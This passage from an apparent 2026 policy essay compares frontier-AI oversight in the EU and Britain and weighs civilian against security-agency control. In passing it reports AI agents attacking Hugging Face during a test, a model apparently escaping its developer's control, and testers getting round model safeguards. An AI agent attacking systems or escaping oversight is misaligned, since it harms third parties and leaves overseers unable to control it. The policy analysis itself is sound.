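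etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also still building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself. It already has the power to recall a model. Until the facilities are ready, it can use outside experts and the developers' own records, which may be enough to deal with a company that has plainly broken the rules. A recall over a disputed ability, like the one that led to the June withdrawal in the United States, would be harder to justify.

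The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. This exemption depends on a system's purpose, not on how dangerous it is. The Act covers a chatbot on general sale that could help someone build a weapon, but not a system made only for the French army, even if both use the same model. The Commission can therefore deal with many of the dangers that worry security officials, as long as they come from a commercial product.

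The exclusion causes more trouble when the Commission needs evidence. The Commission has no spy agency, and the treaties let a member state withhold information if disclosure would harm its essential security interests. For example, French intelligence might know that a terrorist group was using a particular model and decide not to tell the Commission.

The Act also excludes most research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and this exclusion may matter more for frontier development. The Act may therefore not have applied to the unreleased OpenAI model that was mainly responsible for the July attack. After the agents' attacks, Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control. But his strongest remedy is to remove a model from the European market, and an American company that lost that market could keep training the model in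 Texas.

The EU needs cooperation from abroad for a slowdown. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in September that she would invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to pace frontier development, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure*. She also wanted to work with Canada and Britain on testing.

### Britain: an institute without powers

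Britain has the testing capacity that the Commission lacks, but not the Commission's legal powers. The AI Security Institute calls itself the world's largest government team for research on AI safety and security. By April 2026 it had tested more than 30 models, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But developers take part voluntarily, and the institute cannot require them to hand over a model or delay its release.

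After Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a member of the House of Lords complained that the institute had found ways around the models' safeguards, including some that might reveal how to produce dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models "regardless" (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch. Anthropic may have fixed the weaknesses before the release, but under a voluntary system it did not have to prove that to anyone.

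The institute then temporarily lost access. Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, which Mondaq's article calls a first for a major model. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* attributes the interruption to the Trump administration, which had blocked testers outside the United States. By 12 October the institute was testing new American models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If the administration was responsible, a British law would have solved only part of the problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not make an American company defy its own government, and the company might choose not to sell the model there.

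The governing Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. Ministers later planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Neither has happened. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in April that AI has so many applications that "the vast majority" of systems should be regulated at the point of use. Under this approach, a medical regulator deals with AI in hospitals and a financial regulator with AI in banks, while the institute collects evidence about wider risks. Ministers have also pointed to existing law and to new powers over chatbots that produce illegal content.

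This is a reasonable way to regulate a diagnostic tool, since a medical regulator understands the harm a wrong diagnosis can do. It works badly for a frontier model that does damage before anyone has used it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and no hospital or bank regulator would have been responsible for them. Narayan's phrase "the vast majority" allows for exceptions.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both houses, called for a broad AI bill on 14 September. It complained that British regulators cannot test a system before release or prevent the release if the risks are unacceptable (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*). Under its proposals:

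- Systems posing a greater risk would face stricter duties, and the riskiest might need approval before release.
- A single independent body would oversee AI and could punish companies that broke the rules.
- The AI Security Institute would have a larger role and a basis in statute.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights was concerned with privacy, discrimination and people's ability to challenge decisions about them, rather than cyberattacks or weapons. Yet it arrived at much the same remedy as the American bills, a public body that can test a model and block its release. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the committee's list of possible prohibitions includes developing very powerful AI such as superintelligence, with the details left to a public consultation.

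The ministers' caution has some support. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, told the committee that the privacy problems were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". Three lawyers, Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, doubt that one body would know enough about every industry. Both objections concern the breadth of the committee's plan. A short bill covering only the handful of frontier developers, as Labour once promised, would largely avoid them.

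The government's reply was due by 14 November. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the committee, reports that the deadline passed without any commitments (*PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*). The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, had also introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to seriously damage Britain's security by overpowering or getting round human authorities (Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026)). Sobel has thus argued for restriction on both human-rights and security grounds. The bill has no government backing, and bills of this kind rarely become law.

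UK ministers have become more worried about AI but have not asked for a power to restrict it. On 12 October Narayan, the AI minister, told developers that they should "not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). He promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, replied that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). She added that even the duty to report incidents might apply only to the victims.

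At the start of December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could build itself without human control. His main proposal was an international agreement, which he wants to reach during Britain's G20 presidency next year, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Independent experts would check that developers were managing the risks, and developers would report incidents quickly. He also promised £500 million for testing frontier AI and for defences against cyberattacks. The announcement mentions no bill on frontier AI.

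Neither Burnham nor Narayan has said that a restriction must wait for a framework. But Britain has had a capable testing institute since 2023 and still has not created a power to act on its tests. This is a problem for supporters of "framework first", who need preparations to lead to such a power. The institute's findings are still useful without it, since developers can use them to fix a model and other governments can use them as evidence.

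### Civilian or security control

In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) fear that politicians will turn to the security agencies by default if civilian ones are too weak to respond. They accept that the security agencies are experts in their own fields, but argue that these agencies tend towards secrecy and centralised control, struggle to adapt to commercial technology and have little experience of regulating domestic business. They would rather build up CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. Phillips-Robins used to advise a commerce secretary, so he may be more confident in the department than others are.

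Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. A company can't contest a finding it is not allowed to read, and outside researchers can't repeat a classified test. This is already a problem to some extent in the United States, where the White House has not published its testing framework. Intelligence agencies also have little experience of what regulators regularly have to do, which is give reasons, treat competitors alike and defend their decisions in court. They do most of their work without having to persuade the people it affects.

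Leicht and Phillips-Robins are particularly worried about open-weight models. They expect security officials, who have little sympathy for open software, to ban such models if no one has prepared a way to assess them. A ban would hurt researchers and small companies. But nobody can recall published weights, so caution is easier to justify for these models than for one that stays on its developer's computers.

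The National Security Agency also has a conflict of interest. It protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds unknown software flaws is useful for both. The agency might prefer to keep some of those flaws secret rather than have the developer help everyone fix them. The Commerce Department has a conflict too, since it promotes the industry that CAISI tests.

Supporters of security control reply that only the security agencies have the classified knowledge and the cleared staff. Representative Josh Gottheimer cited the need for clearances when he defended his plan for National Security Agency reviews. If a model gives correct advice on nine of the ten steps towards a biological weapon, the level of alarm should depend on whether the tenth step is the hard one, and the people who know may not be free to say. Testers also need to know what hostile groups are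 trying to do, or they may spend months on a danger that nobody is pursuing.

Civilian agencies can also use classified information, because governments give clearances to people, who can work in a civilian agency. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses power stations and holds public hearings, but it also uses classified intelligence to decide what kind of attack a plant must withstand. Britain's AI Security Institute is also civilian and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. However, clearances take time, and an intelligence agency may still share less than a civilian tester needs.

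Classified knowledge also matters much less for loss of control. The best public evidence about the July attack came from OpenAI's own records and from three investigators at METR, a private organisation. An investigator in such a case needs access to the company's computers and an understanding of how AI agents behave. Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, have proposed that CAISI track how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves (MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*). CAISI is a civilian office, and the bill would not give it the power to make companies take part.

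Civilian control does not guarantee openness either. California exempts incident reports filed under SB 53 from its public-records law. The European Commission has not named the developers that received its safety questions. In Britain, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had waited almost two months for the AI Security Institute to confirm a meeting. But judges and legislators can usually make a civilian body explain itself, which is much harder when the evidence is classified.

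In one workable arrangement, security agencies would test models for weapons and serious hacking capabilities, and a civilian regulator would decide whether to restrict them. The agencies would send the regulator a written finding, and if the developer objected, judges or lawyers with security clearance could examine the secret parts. The regulator might find it hard to overrule an alarming report from an intelligence agency, but it would at least have to take responsibility for the decision. If a model had already escaped its developer's control, the regulator could act before the classified tests were finished, because the evidence would be in the developer's records.
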